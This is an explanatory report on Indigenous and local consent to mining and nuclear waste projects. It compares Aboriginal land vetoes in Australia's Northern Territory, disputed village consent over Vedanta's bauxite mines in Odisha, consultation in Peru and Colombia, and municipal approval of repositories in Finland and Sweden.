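Article 22 protects individuals from decisions about themselves, whereas Aboriginal landowners in Australia's Northern Territory decide as a group whether a company may explore their land for minerals. If they refuse, normally nobody can apply to explore there for five years. They have had some form of this veto since the 1970s, but today they can use it only at the exploration stage, before anyone knows whether the land contains anything worth mining.

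### What international law requires

Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) is the standard that projects on Indigenous peoples' lands should have their agreement, given without pressure, in advance and with full information. It rests mainly on two documents. One is the 1989 Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, which binds the two dozen or so countries that have ratified it. Australia has not ratified it. Under the Convention, governments must consult Indigenous peoples before permitting mineral exploration on their lands, with the aim of reaching agreement or consent.

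The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples followed in 2007. Australia voted against it, along with Canada, New Zealand and the United States, but endorsed it two years later. The Declaration is not a treaty. Under article 32, governments should consult Indigenous peoples "in order to obtain" their consent before approving a project that affects their land.

Lawyers and governments disagree about what happens when a government consults properly and the people still say no. Governments that want to go ahead can point out that article 10 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples forbids moving Indigenous peoples off their land without their consent, and that the drafters could have used the same words for mines but didn't. The Central Land Council, which represents Aboriginal people in the southern half of the Northern Territory, takes the view that people who can't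 refuse haven't consented. In its *CLC Submission to Parliamentary Inquiry Critical Minerals* (2026), the council says true free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) includes the right to withhold consent, as well as enough time and freedom from coercion.

James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on Indigenous rights, argued in 2009 that the Declaration gives no general veto, but that the more a project would harm a people, the stronger the case for requiring their agreement. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had reasoned similarly in 2007, when it held that Suriname needed the Saramaka people's consent to large projects with a major impact on their territory. The principle makes sense, but somebody has to judge how serious the harm would be, and that is often the government that wants the mine.

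Whether people can stop a project therefore usually depends on national law, as it did when villages in Odisha, India, voted on a bauxite mine. Australia had given some Aboriginal landowners that power three decades before the Declaration.

### How the veto works

In the 1970s Justice Edward Woodward led a royal commission on Aboriginal land rights. According to the Northern Land Council's *Mining Exploration and Production*, he believed that to deny Aboriginal people the right to prevent mining was "to deny the reality of their land rights". Parliament then passed the *Aboriginal Land Rights (Northern Territory) Act 1976*.

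The veto applies on Aboriginal land, which makes up about half of the Territory and is owned by land trusts on behalf of its traditional owners. Landowners elsewhere in the Territory have much less power. The Environmental Defenders Office's *Exploring for minerals in the Northern Territory* (2023) explains that a cattle farmer can object to an exploration licence, but the minister decides whether to grant it.

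A company that wants to explore Aboriginal land first needs the Territory mining minister's permission to negotiate. It then sends the land council a detailed plan that covers matters such as roads, water use and the number of workers. The plan must also describe how the company might mine anything it finds.

The land council holds meetings with the traditional owners. The company can explain its plan at the first meeting, but the owners can exclude the company from later ones. The council may consent only if it is satisfied that the owners understand the terms and agree to them "as a group". It must also consult other Aboriginal communities that the exploration may affect, but they can't block it. People who live downstream of a mine may therefore bear much of the harm but have only a right to be consulted.

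The two sides have 22 months to negotiate, starting on the 1 January after the council receives the application, and they can agree to extend the period. If the council makes no decision in time, the application lapses. The 1987 version of the law instead treated the council's silence as consent.

If the council refuses, the company that applied must wait five years, and then gets the first chance to reapply. The land council can ask the federal minister to allow an earlier application, but the minister can agree only if the council refused for some reason other than wanting more money. A council that refuses as a bargaining tactic therefore risks losing the project for five years.

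Another rule discourages hold-outs. A company must compensate the owners for damage and disturbance caused by exploration, but the terms may not include a payment for consent itself. The rule is less strict than it sounds, because the compensation can reflect the value of the minerals the company removes, and any later mining agreement must include payments to the land council.

The federal government can override a refusal by having the Governor-General, the Crown's representative, proclaim that the national interest requires the exploration. The company and the land council then have at least 180 days to agree on terms. If they fail, either can ask for a mining commissioner, who tries conciliation and then arbitrates. If the council won't sign the resulting agreement, the minister signs in its name. No government seems to have used this override, though both sides negotiate knowing that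 it exists.

### Why owners get only one chance to refuse

Under the original Act, owners could refuse exploration, and those who allowed it could still refuse a mine. Mining companies complained that they could spend years finding a deposit and then not be allowed to mine it. The *Aboriginal Land Rights (Northern Territory) Amendment Act (No. 3) 1987* limited the right of refusal to the exploration stage. Owners who consent to exploration can still negotiate the terms of a mine, but they can no longer refuse it.

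If a company and a land council can't agree on terms for a mine within a year, either can take the dispute to a mining commissioner, who sets the terms they should have reached in a fair commercial negotiation. If the council refuses to sign, the minister can again sign for it. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, the owners have the protection of a property rule before exploration and of something close to a liability rule afterwards.

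An example shows why companies wanted this. Suppose exploration costs 10 and has a one-in-five chance of finding a deposit worth 100 to the company, while a mine would do 20 worth of harm to the owners. Exploring is worthwhile because a one-in-five chance of a surplus of 80 is worth 16, more than the cost of 10. But if the owners can still refuse after a discovery, they can ask for much more than 20. If they settle for their harm plus half the surplus, they get 60 and the company keeps 40. A one-in-five chance of 40 is worth only 8, so the company doesn't explore and the owners get nothing. If the company instead expects an arbitrator to set the payment at 30, it would keep 70 from a discovery. A one-in-five chance of that is worth 14, so it explores.

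The early decision hurts owners when a mine turns out more harmful than they expected. Suppose the mine would dry up springs they value at 150. They would have refused it at any price the company could afford, but they have already given up the right to refuse and may get 30.

The "prior" and "informed" requirements of free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) conflict here. The Environmental Defenders Office, a legal charity, points out that owners must decide "when the least information is available" about a future mine and its effects. At that stage, even the company doesn't know whether there will be a mine, how big it would be or how much water it would need.

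Under the Act, the minister can stop a proposed mine if it differs from the company's original description and would do so much damage that the land council would never have agreed to exploration. But the minister must also be satisfied that the national interest doesn't require the mine, so the owners depend on a politician's judgment at the stage when they know most about the mine.

The single decision may also lead to more refusals. Most exploration finds nothing worth mining, so many owners might allow it if they could still refuse a mine later. Currently, a group that would accept a few drill holes but never an open pit has to refuse the drill holes.

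### What the figures show

The Central Land Council's figures on how applications ended allow a comparison of two periods. The older figures come from a council report for the year to June 2006, which also compared that year with the one before, and the recent figures come from its *Annual Report 2023–24* (2024).

| Year to June | Applications received | Consents | Refusals | Withdrawals | Still under negotiation | Average years to a decision |
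|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 50 | 46 | 29 | 35 | 149 | 1.5 |
| 2006 | 65 | 35 | 15 | 18 | 146 | 2.3 |
| 2020 | 46 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 204 | no decisions |
| 2021 | 35 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 197 | 3.5 |
| 2022 | 59 | 0 | 10 | 21 | 206 | 5.4 |
| 2023 | 55 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 276 | no decisions |
| 2024 | 39 | 22 | 2 | 6 | 306 | 2.6 |

Landowners use their veto quite often, though they consent to most of the applications they decide. They refused 44 of the 125 applications decided in the two earlier years (35%) and 14 of the 38 decided in the five recent years (37%). American city councils, by contrast, almost never refuse police surveillance technology.

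The two rates may be similar partly by chance, because one project can involve several applications. Seven agreements covered 31 licences in 2006, and four of the ten refusals in 2022 concerned a single project. In addition, another table in the same annual report gives 12 completed applications for 2022, although the refusals and withdrawals above add up to 31.

The number of decisions has changed far more than the rate of refusal. The council went from about 62 decisions a year to fewer than eight, while applications under negotiation more than doubled. The pandemic probably explains some of this because it restricted visits to remote communities, but there were no decisions in the year to June 2023 either. The council recovered somewhat the following year, when it brought 20 applications to a first meeting with owners, up from five.

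The average time to a decision makes the process look faster than it is, because it leaves out applications still waiting. That average was 2.6 years in 2024, close to the 2.3 years in 2006. But at its 2024 rate of 30 completed applications a year, the council would need about ten years to clear the 306 pending, even if no new ones arrived. At the 2006 rate of 68 a year, it would need four and a half years.

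Companies cause some of the delay. In 2006 the council blamed part of it on an applicant that was looking for joint venture partners. In 2024 it complained that companies declined to attend meetings, often after it had committed a lot of resources to those meetings. Withdrawals are also hard to interpret. The company may expect a refusal, or it may have run out of money or interest.

The veto hasn't ended mining on Aboriginal land. Mines there produce more than 80% of the Territory's minerals by value, according to the Central Land Council's *Making mining agreements*. In 2022, about a third of the land was under an exploration licence or an application for one. Its mines include Newmont's gold operation in the Tanami Desert, which produced about 448,000 ounces in 2023. However, the 80% figure includes large mines that opened before the Act, such as the manganese mine on Groote Eylandt, so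 it is weak evidence of how many new mines owners would accept.

The government pays an amount equal to the mining royalties from Aboriginal land into a fund that supplies about 60% of the two main land councils' budgets, according to the Northern and Central Land Councils' *Feedback to the Northern Territory Department of Industry, Tourism and Trade* (2024). The councils therefore have a financial reason to favour consent, but they must follow the owners' instructions, and the refusals suggest that they often do.

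### Ranger and Jabiluka

The two best-known disputes concern uranium on the land of the Mirarr people, near Kakadu National Park. Parliament wrote an exception into the 1976 Act so that the owners couldn't veto the Ranger mine. An official inquiry acknowledged in 1977 that they opposed it but concluded that "their opposition should not be allowed to prevail". The Northern Land Council could only negotiate terms, and it signed an agreement in 1978.

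The Ranger mine produced uranium from 1981 until January 2021. The Northern Land Council now plays an important part in restoring the site. The traditional owners, who had no power to prevent the mine from opening, now have a formal role on the technical committee that oversees the restoration.

In 1982 the Northern Land Council signed an agreement to allow mining at nearby Jabiluka. Mirarr leaders later said that the owners had consented under pressure, but their consent still counted under the Act. By the late 1990s the mining company Energy Resources of Australia (ERA) had government approval and had begun to dig a tunnel to the ore. In 1998 thousands of people joined the Mirarr in a blockade that lasted eight months, and the campaign reached UNESCO's World Heritage Committee.

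ERA never mined the deposit commercially. It filled in the tunnel and in 2005 signed an agreement not to develop Jabiluka without the Mirarr's consent. In July 2024 the Territory government refused to renew ERA's lease, and the company went to court.

Jabiluka is often cited as a mine that its traditional owners, the Mirarr, refused. They eventually did so through protest and then a contract, because the statute no longer gave them a veto. Few other groups could repeat this. The Mirarr were helped by a famous national park next door, many Australians' existing opposition to uranium mining, and a company that cared about its reputation.

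### Native title: a right to negotiate

Much of the Territory's remaining land comes under the Native Title Act 1993, which recognises rights that Aboriginal people hold under their own laws and customs. A government decision that reduces those rights is a "future act", and the Australian Law Reform Commission's *Fulfilling the Promise of Mabo* (2026) gives the grant of an exploration licence as an example. Native title holders can't veto future acts.

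Native title holders often can't negotiate before the government grants an exploration licence. The Territory government treats every application for mineral exploration as suitable for the "expedited procedure", which allows it to grant a licence without an agreement. Native title holders have four months to object. They can usually negotiate over a mine, but if the talks fail, the company can ask a tribunal to decide. The Central Land Council argues that such negotiations are not free from coercion, because native title holders know that the company may get its mine anyway.

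By the time a company wants to build a mine, owners under the Land Rights Act can't refuse either, and an arbitrator can settle the terms. The main difference is that they could refuse earlier, at the exploration stage, so the company had to offer exploration terms they would accept.

A right weaker than a veto can still produce reasonable agreements. The Central Land Council says it has negotiated terms for native title holders that protect sacred sites and provide training, jobs and reasonable payments. It is hard to establish whether owners with a veto get more, partly because mining agreements are usually confidential. Comparing the amount of exploration is also difficult, because companies go where they expect to find minerals, and land with a veto may differ in geology from land without one. The Central Land Council deals with both kinds of land, so researchers could compare neighbouring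 areas in its region that have similar geology but different consent rules.

In June 2026 the Law Reform Commission published a review of the native title rules. *Billions owed* (Torre 2026) reports that the review found unfairness, inefficiency and discrimination. The law firm Maddocks (2026) counts 86 recommendations, which would expand native title holders' procedural rights and tie those rights to the impact of each project. The link to impact resembles Anaya's approach to free, prior and informed consent. The finding of inefficiency suggests that taking away the veto doesn't by itself make the process quick.

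### The argument over delay

The Territory government wants more mining, sooner. In 2022, a taskforce it set up called for "speedy development" and for removing barriers to investment. Industry has a similar concern about minerals such as lithium and rare earths, which manufacturers need for batteries and magnets. The Minerals Council of Australia's *MCA submission to Federal Parliament Critical Minerals inquiry* (2026) argues that regions will benefit only if projects can get from approval to construction, though this argument is about approvals in general, not Aboriginal consent.

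The land councils accept that applications take a long time but dispute the cause. In their 2024 reply to the government, they asked for enough money to handle applications promptly. The Central Land Council alone covers about 780,000 square kilometres, an area larger than France, and many of the owners it must consult live in remote places and speak different languages. More staff would shorten the queue without weakening the owners' right to refuse, which makes this the easiest reform to defend. However, it would not help companies that want consent rather than a faster decision.

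The councils also say that companies and the government waste time. Applicants often don't understand the land rights system and expect answers too quickly. Some companies keep licences for years without exploring much, because ministers routinely exempt them from a rule requiring them to give up part of the area. The government has also paid companies to explore Aboriginal land before anyone had checked it for sacred sites, so the companies had funding but couldn't start work.

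The Central Land Council adds in its 2026 submission on critical minerals that some companies treat consent as "a box-ticking exercise" and withhold feasibility studies and impact assessments even when the owners ask for them. If so, companies could reduce the information problem by sharing what they already know, even though nobody can describe a mine that doesn't exist yet. The council also wants agreements to include regular reviews and permanent liaison committees, so that owners keep some influence after their one decision.

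Past mines also affect decisions on new applications. At the former Redbank copper mine near the Gulf of Carpentaria, investigators found pollution more than 40 kilometres downstream, and erosion from the mine damaged sacred sites. Traditional owners are now considering applications to explore for copper and other metals on nearby land, and the land councils think the owners are very unlikely to agree. Cleaning up Redbank would probably reduce refusals there more than shortening the negotiations would.

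The government can also change what an exploration licence allows. A bill before the Territory's parliament in March 2026 would let licence holders take bulk samples using explosives and a mobile crusher. The Central Land Council (2026) called this a route to "de-facto mining" and argued that other parts of the bill conflict with the federal Act, including one that would treat a permit to enter Aboriginal land as consent to preliminary exploration. The council had one week to comment on the bill. Companies need samples to find out whether a deposit is worth mining, so the dispute is partly about how much they may take. But the owners' only veto comes before exploration, so when a licence allows more, they have to agree to more in advance.

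## Village votes on bauxite mining in Odisha, India

In the eastern Indian state of Odisha, government officials run the village meetings about mining, and the government usually wants the mine. The land councils that run such meetings in Australia's Northern Territory have to follow the Aboriginal owners' instructions. The mining company Vedanta has sought to mine bauxite, the ore of aluminium, in two ranges of hills in Odisha to supply the same refinery. At Niyamgiri, all the villages that voted in 2013 rejected the mine, which never opened. At Sijimali, official records show that village assemblies consented in 2023, but villagers say that officials forged their signatures or obtained them by deception.

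### What the Forest Rights Act gives villagers

India passed the Forest Rights Act in 2006 for people who had lived in forests for generations without legal title. The Act recognises their rights to the plots they farm and to forests they share. They claim these rights through the gram sabha, an assembly of all the adults in a village.

An assembly's power to veto a mine comes largely from a 2009 order by the central environment ministry, rather than from an express provision of the Act. The order required the consent of the affected assemblies before anyone could clear forest for another use. At least half of a village's adults must attend the assembly. The ministry approves clearance in two stages, first in principle (Stage I) and then finally (Stage II). Under rules from 2022, it can give final approval and leave the state government to settle forest rights afterwards.

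### Niyamgiri: twelve refusals

Vedanta built its refinery at Lanjigarh, at the foot of the Niyamgiri hills, before it had permission to mine them. The state-owned Odisha Mining Corporation was to mine roughly 75 million tonnes of bauxite from the hilltop for the refinery. The Dongria Kondh, a people of about 8,000, live on the slopes and worship the hills' deity, Niyamraja. In 2010 the environment ministry refused final clearance because of violations of forest rights and harm to the environment, and the corporation challenged the refusal in the Supreme Court.

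On 18 April 2013, the Court ordered the village assemblies to consider the villagers' claims within three months, including whether mining would violate their right to worship. The ministry then had two months to decide on the mine in light of the results. Because the ministry made the final decision, the assemblies formally had less than a veto. The Court also ordered a judicial officer with the rank of district judge to observe the proceedings and certify that neither the company nor either government had influenced them.

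The state government was one of the project's proposers, since its own company was going to run the mine, and it also chose which villages would vote. It picked 12, arguing that they were the closest to the mine. According to OdishaChannel's *Niyamgiri tribals opposition mining yet again* (2014), the villagers' organization demanded votes in all 112 villages in the area. The central ministry for tribal affairs also objected to limiting the vote to 12.

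The 12 villages voted one after another between 18 July and 19 August 2013, with a judge and reporters watching, and each unanimously rejected the mine. The environment ministry also rejected it in January 2014.

The villagers kept their hills but had to keep defending them. Indian law doesn't set how long a refusal stands, whereas in the Northern Territory it stands for five years. In 2016 the mining corporation asked the Supreme Court to allow new votes, and the Court declined. The central home ministry later linked the villagers' organization to Maoist rebels, and police arrested several of the organization's members. In 2023 police charged nine activists under an anti-terrorism law but later dropped that charge.

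The refinery had already shut for several months from December 2012 because it lacked bauxite, but it survived and afterwards bought ore from further away. The Polis Project's *Digging in their heels to protect Tij Raja’s abode* reports that it has run below capacity since the Niyamgiri plan failed. The state mining corporation now supplies it from elsewhere in Odisha, and the corporation and Vedanta have argued in court about the price. In October 2026 the state's High Court refused to restore an earlier pricing arrangement, according to OrissaPOST's *Vedanta’s pricing plea dismissed* (2026). Odisha Diary's *Odisha CM Commits to provide local bauxite for Vedanta’s alumina refinery* (2026) reports that the chief minister had promised the refinery local bauxite days before the ruling.

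Vedanta therefore lost a convenient source of ore but kept its business in Odisha. The refusals left a large refinery in need of bauxite, which increased demand for mines on other hills.

### Sijimali: consent on paper

In early 2023 the state auctioned the right to mine Sijimali, and Vedanta won. The lease area is 1,548 hectares, 708 of them forest, and holds an estimated 311 million tonnes of bauxite, about four times as much as Niyamgiri. The villagers, mostly Kondh and other tribal people, along with Dalits, worship a deity on this hill too. In August 2023 some of them blocked company officials and police from entering the hills, and police arrested nearly two dozen people. Large crowds denounced the mine at public hearings that October.

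According to the official records, village assemblies then consented on 8 December. Frontline (2026), an Indian magazine, obtained the resolutions from ten villages under the right to information law and followed up in several of them. It found that:

- all eight meetings in Rayagada district supposedly began at 10 a.m. with the same officials present;
- the 103 people listed as consenting in the village of Bundel included two boys who were 10 and 7 when the magazine reported on them, about two years later;
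- one thumbprint in Kantamal belonged to a man who, according to his neighbours, had died years earlier;
- at least 16 of the 85 signatures in Aliguna belonged to people who, villagers said, had never lived there.

Residents of the eight villages said no meeting had taken place. In two villages in the neighbouring district of Kalahandi, people said officials had collected signatures for "developmental works" without mentioning the forest. Mongabay India's *A bauxite mining project contested consent and growing tensions* (2026) cites a law school study that found records of assemblies in two villages where the census counted no inhabitants. Frontline reports that about 48 families farm there but do not live there permanently.

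Frontline matched names against identity cards, but it relied on villagers to say who had died or stayed away, and most of those villagers oppose the mine. The evidence of simultaneous meetings is stronger because it comes from the state's own papers. A clerk could have copied the same time onto eight forms by mistake, but that wouldn't explain why small children consented.

The state denies any fraud. Rayagada's collector, the head of the district administration, reported in August 2025 that officials had held eight separate meetings, "strictly ensuring compliance" with the Act. The state also told the High Court that it had video of the proceedings and that the people complaining had attended. Villagers answer that police brought in outsiders and photographed them holding posters. The elected head of one local council, whom the collector listed as present, has said she signed none of the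 resolutions. The state could resolve much of this dispute by releasing the video and letting residents identify the people in it.

Vedanta did not answer Frontline's questions. In a reply to the National Green Tribunal, which hears environmental cases, Vedanta (2026) said that the records showed compliance with the Forest Rights Act.

Between 30 August and 4 September 2024, the ten villages held assemblies of their own and unanimously refused consent for the mine. No judge watched these meetings either, so they don't prove that everyone opposes the mine. But the refusals are consistent with what people had said at the public hearings, before the disputed consent.

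### A dispute that each body passed on

Two local councils asked the High Court to cancel the 2023 resolutions. In March 2025 the Court said it did not "want to be drawn into this dispute on facts" and told the central government to take note of the complaints.

In the summer of 2025, the environment ministry's expert committee on forests put off its decision because the state's reports did not address the villagers' allegations, according to Outlook Business' *Centre Defers Decision on Vedanta's Proposal to Divert 708 ha Forest Land*. The state then forwarded a response from the two district collectors, the officials accused of faking the meetings, who affirmed that everything had been fair. In December the committee recommended approval, noting that these confirmations "form the basis" of compliance. The ministry gave Stage I approval on 31 December 2025, on condition that the state ensure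 compliance with the Act.

The road to the mine has a separate clearance, which villagers challenged before the tribunal, arguing that the road belonged to the mining project. The distinction matters because a non-mining project can start clearing forest sooner, as The Reporters' Collective's *Odisha's road for Vedanta's bauxite mine* explains. Majhi and three other villagers (2026), in *Table / Key filed by the Appellants*, list documents, stamped by Vedanta, in which a state corporation applied for the road. The corporation didn't mention that the road would serve five villages until a forest official asked why it wasn't part of the mining proposal. Vedanta replies that about 1,500 people in those villages have no road, and that a road can serve both them and a mine.

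In April 2026, about 250 villagers tried to block work on the road, and more than 60 people, 40 of them police, were hurt in clashes. Police say the villagers attacked first, which the villagers deny. The following night police raided Kantamal, where residents say officers dragged people from their homes and beat them.

In July, Vedanta told the tribunal that the mine itself now had its final forest and environmental clearances. It also argued that the tribunal has no jurisdiction over the Forest Rights Act. If that is right, the tribunal can't examine the signatures. The High Court has declined to examine them, and the ministry has accepted the district's word. No independent body seems to have ruled on whether the consent was genuine.

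Opponents of the mining face criminal charges. Rout (2026), in *‘Sole earning member’*, counts at least 40 police cases since 2023. Five of them name at least 155 people and refer to 900 unidentified others, so almost anyone in the area might fear arrest. In October 2026 police arrested a doctor, Randall Sequeira, and a protest leader, Laxman Naik. Police accuse Sequeira of involvement in violence, according to Hindustan Times' *Odisha tribals protest doctor’s arrest; police allege anti-mining violence role* (2026). The courts have not yet tested the allegations in the five cases.

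### How to manufacture consent

| | Niyamgiri, 2013 | Sijimali, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the villages | State government (12 of 112) | State and district officials (10 of more than 40 in the foothills) |
| Who ran the meetings | State officials | District officials |
| Timing | One at a time, over a month | Eight at the same hour |
| Who verified the result | A judicial officer at the meetings | The district administration itself |
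| Pressure | Armed police in the area | Arrests four months earlier; villagers report police on the day |
| Official result | Unanimous refusal | Unanimous consent |

In both cases, the state wanted the mine, chose the villages and organized the meetings. The most important difference was probably the judge, because an official can't easily record a meeting that never happened if a judge has to certify it. Spacing out the votes let reporters attend. But Niyamgiri was also famous by 2013, with campaigners abroad and the Supreme Court waiting for the results, so two cases can't show how much a judge would achieve without that attention.

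Officials who control the procedure can change the result by leaving out the villages most likely to refuse, or by adding the question after people have signed. In India Environment Portal's *Nod to Vedanta on paper but villagers unaware of consent*, a professor who studied power companies' violations describes registers in which villagers put their thumbprints at the edge of the page, while the agenda and decision columns stay partly blank until later. People's Archive of Rural India's *It's A Steal* reports that in an iron ore case in Odisha, seven villages had resolutions in identical language, with more than 2,000 purported signatures and thumbprints.

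Even a properly recorded refusal may not reach the central government. The Hindu reports that seven villages in Odisha opposed two coal plants in 2012, but that the district administration sent the central government resolutions approving them.

Crude forgery takes little work to detect. If 16 of Aliguna's 85 signatures were false, an inspector who picked ten names at random and went to find those people would have about an 89% chance of catching at least one false name. This check wouldn't detect intimidation, since a frightened person may confirm a signature. It would also need an inspector who doesn't answer to the district.

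The Supreme Court strengthened village consent in November 2026, in a case about a cement company's limestone mine elsewhere in Odisha. Village assemblies there had unanimously refused consent in January 2020, but the state acquired the land anyway (Supreme Court of India, *Bibol Toppo vs State Of Odisha*, 2026). The Court cancelled the acquisition and criticized the High Court for reducing consent to "a paper formality" (Mohanty, *SC quashes Odisha's 2021 land acquisition for Dalmia Cement mining project*, 2026). The state may start a new acquisition if it follows the law.

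That judgment rests on a different statute, which covers land acquisition, and helps most where villagers are officially recorded as having refused. At Sijimali the official record shows consent, so the villagers would first have to get someone to examine it. They can't count on much help from the central government. In September 2026 the tribal affairs ministry said it had no position on whether clearing a forest requires its residents' consent, according to Nitnaware's *Campaign for Survival and Dignity condemns tribal ministry’s latest stand*.

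### Tribal self-government and forest loss

Gulzar, Lal and Pasquale (2024), in *Representation and Forest Conservation*, provide the best quantitative evidence on what happens to Indian forests when tribal people gain local power. They studied PESA, a 1996 law that extended elected village councils to India's Scheduled Areas, regions with large tribal populations. The law reserves at least half the council seats, and every council head position, for members of Scheduled Tribes.

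States held their first elections under PESA in different years. The researchers used satellite data to compare forest changes before and after those elections in villages covered by the law with changes over the same years in villages it didn't cover. This method accounts for fixed differences between the two groups, such as hillier land, but it assumes that their forests would otherwise have followed similar trends.

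The elections increased tree canopy by an estimated average of about 3% a year and slowed deforestation. The effects were larger where there was more forest at the start. Deforestation also fell more near mines, which suggests that the new councils made mining harder or at least less destructive. Councils without the reserved seats did not have the same effect.

This is good evidence that it matters who holds local office, but weak evidence about the effect of vetoes. PESA gave tribal people seats, budgets and a right to consultation before the state acquires land, and the study can't separate the effects of these provisions. The researchers found no clear additional effect from the Forest Rights Act, which comes closer to a veto. That may only be because states applied the Act poorly, as the record at Sijimali suggests. Forest cover is also an incomplete measure of success, because it leaves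 out the jobs and revenue that the unopened mines would have brought.

### Consultation without refusal in Peru and Colombia

Unlike Australia, Peru and Colombia have ratified Convention 169, the treaty on consulting Indigenous peoples. Peru passed a law on prior consultation in 2011, two years after more than 30 people died in clashes over Amazon land at Bagua. The government runs the consultation. If the government and the community don't agree, the government decides, though it must still protect the community's rights.

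The political scientist Marcela Torres Wong examined consultations on mining, oil and gas in Peru and Bolivia in *Natural Resources, Extraction and Indigenous Rights in Latin America* (2018). All the completed consultations she studied ended with the communities' approval. By contrast, Aboriginal landowners in the southern Northern Territory, who do have a veto, refused more than a third of the applications they decided.

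A 100% approval rate doesn't mean that every community wanted the project. Torres Wong found that groups determined to stop extraction tended to rely on protest, while those that took part in consultations were often willing to negotiate for benefits. People who know they can't refuse also have good reason to sign and get what they can. In *Consúltame de verdad*, a 2018 study for Oxfam and the Peruvian group CooperAcción, Ana Leyva criticized the mining ministry for consulting late, after others had made the main decisions about a project. By then, a community can influence little except the terms.

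There seems to be no similarly clear count of approvals for Colombia. Its Constitutional Court has repeatedly held that consultation gives communities no veto, but since 2009 it has required their consent for some projects with especially severe effects, such as displacing them. In the case that established this, the Court suspended the Mandé Norte copper and gold project because the government had not properly consulted the Indigenous and Afro-Colombian communities there. Communities in Colombia can therefore sometimes stop a project by proving that the government didn't consult them properly, even if their objection in a proper consultation wouldn't have stopped it.

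## Local consent to nuclear waste repositories in Finland, Sweden and the United States

In Finland and Sweden, municipalities can refuse a nuclear waste repository, and each country has a site that its host municipality accepted. The United States gave Nevada a right to object, but Congress overrode its objection in 2002, and the project later lost its funding. The contrast suggests that a right to refuse pushes the developer towards places that will agree, and that agreement there tends to last. Supporters of local vetoes also cite it as evidence that a veto can speed a project up, but it supports that stronger claim less well.

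Spent nuclear fuel stays dangerous for at least 100,000 years. Most countries that have it plan to bury it in sealed canisters several hundred metres down in rock. One site can serve a whole country, so the people living near it bear a risk for everyone who used the electricity. Unlike a mine, a repository can often be built elsewhere, so a single refusal costs the developer much less.

### Finland

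Under Finland's Nuclear Energy Act of 1987, the government can't approve a nuclear facility unless the host municipality's council is in favour. It can't override a refusal, according to *Is There a Nordic Model of Final Disposal of Spent Nuclear Fuel?* (Litmanen, Kari and colleagues, 2017). The council has to decide before the government rules in principle that the project serves society. The licences to build and operate come years later.

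Eurajoki, a municipality on Finland's west coast, already had a nuclear power station at Olkiluoto, but its municipal report contained a sentence forbidding a waste repository, and councillors voted in 1993 to keep that sentence. They deleted it in December 1994, after Parliament had banned both exports and imports of nuclear waste. The export ban meant that the fuel might stay in pools at the power station if no repository was built, and the import ban removed the worry about foreign waste. Councillors had also heard that the repository might be built a few hundred metres away in the next municipality, which would then collect the property tax.

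In *Compensation as Means for Local Acceptance*, Kojo (2008) reconstructed the bargaining that followed, using minutes that became available to researchers only after a court ruling in 2006. The power company TVO had supplied about a third of Eurajoki's tax revenue in the late 1980s. Between 1998 and 2000, local politicians and company managers agreed on a package worth roughly €11 million. Nearly €10 million of that was loans, mostly for a new home for the elderly. Posiva, the repository company, in effect repaid the loan for the home by renting a mansion from the municipality.

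These are small sums for a project of this size. Three other municipalities were still candidates when the talks began, so Eurajoki could not demand much. In Kojo's account, a few leading politicians controlled the veto in practice, and they used it to get money rather than a safer repository. Eurajoki cited increased safety risks in a draft request to the state for more property tax, but removed the argument after the companies objected.

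The council approved the repository in January 2000 by 20 votes to 7, and the government approved it that December. Parliament ratified the decision in May 2001 by 159 votes to 3, with 37 members absent, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Finland approves world's first waste site*.

On 22 October 2026 Finland's government gave Posiva the world's first operating licence for a spent fuel repository, 22 years after construction began (eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026)). The licence covers up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium. The nuclear regulator must still inspect the facility before any fuel goes in, and Posiva has not given a detailed start-up schedule (World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026)).

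In 1983 the Finnish authorities set a timetable to choose a site by the end of 2000 and begin disposal in about 2020. The Finnish Government's *The decision in principle by the Government on 21 December 2000* (2000) met the first deadline, but the country has missed the second by more than six years. That delay came during the technical work and safety review, after the municipality had consented, so the veto does not seem to have slowed the project. The timely choice of site does not show that the veto sped the project up either, because the timetable was set four years before the veto existed.

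### Sweden

Sweden first tried to find a site without asking for local consent. From the late 1970s, a state agency and then SKB, the nuclear industry's waste company, drilled test holes to find the best rock. They presented the drilling as research and told residents little about it. People protested in most of the municipalities where they drilled, according to *Stakeholder involvement in Swedish nuclear waste management* (2007). At Kynnefjäll on the west coast, residents guarded the roads day and night for almost twenty years, and nobody ever drilled there. At two other places, SKB called the police to remove protesters. SKB ended the programme in 1985, after investigating about ten locations.

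SKB then argued that suitable rock was common in Sweden, so it could give more weight to local acceptance. The national geological survey thought the evidence was too limited to support this. The argument suited SKB, which would have had a problem if the best rock lay under a town that opposed the repository. A veto can therefore reduce safety if it leads a developer to choose a site with local support over a better one. How much it reduces safety depends on how far canisters and clay can compensate for ordinary rock.

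In October 1992 SKB wrote to all 286 Swedish municipalities, offering a feasibility study that involved no drilling and committed them to nothing. A handful showed interest, all in the sparsely populated north. The councils of two, Storuman and Malå, accepted because they were free to withdraw later. Residents of both then voted against going further, with 71% opposed in Storuman in 1995 and 54% in Malå in 1997. In a survey, 55% of Storuman's voters said they had made up their minds when they first heard of the plan.

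SKB turned to municipalities that already had nuclear facilities. Varberg, which had a minor earthquake around the time of the invitation, declined. Östhammar agreed after four weeks and Oskarshamn after 17 months. After detailed studies in both, SKB chose Forsmark in Östhammar in 2009. The two municipalities had negotiated together for benefits worth about €200 million, with three-quarters going to the one that did not get the repository, so neither had to undercut the other to avoid getting nothing.

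Östhammar's council gave its final approval in October 2020 by 38 votes to 7, with three abstentions (Dalton, *Sweden / Municipality Approves Repository Plans, Paving Way For Gov't Go-Ahead*, 2020). The government approved the project in January 2022, almost eleven years after SKB applied. A court's doubts about whether the copper canisters would last partly caused the delay. Work began at Forsmark in January 2025 (Joule Post, *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026*, 2026), more than 32 years after SKB's letter.

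In theory, Sweden's government can override a municipality's veto. But Pettersson (2025), in *Development and implementation of stakeholder engagement strategies from a governance perspective*, explains that it may not do so if a willing municipality has a suitable site. If SKB is right that good rock is common, one willing municipality anywhere in the country would be enough to keep the government from overriding the others. The government has also said that hosting a spent fuel repository must be voluntary.

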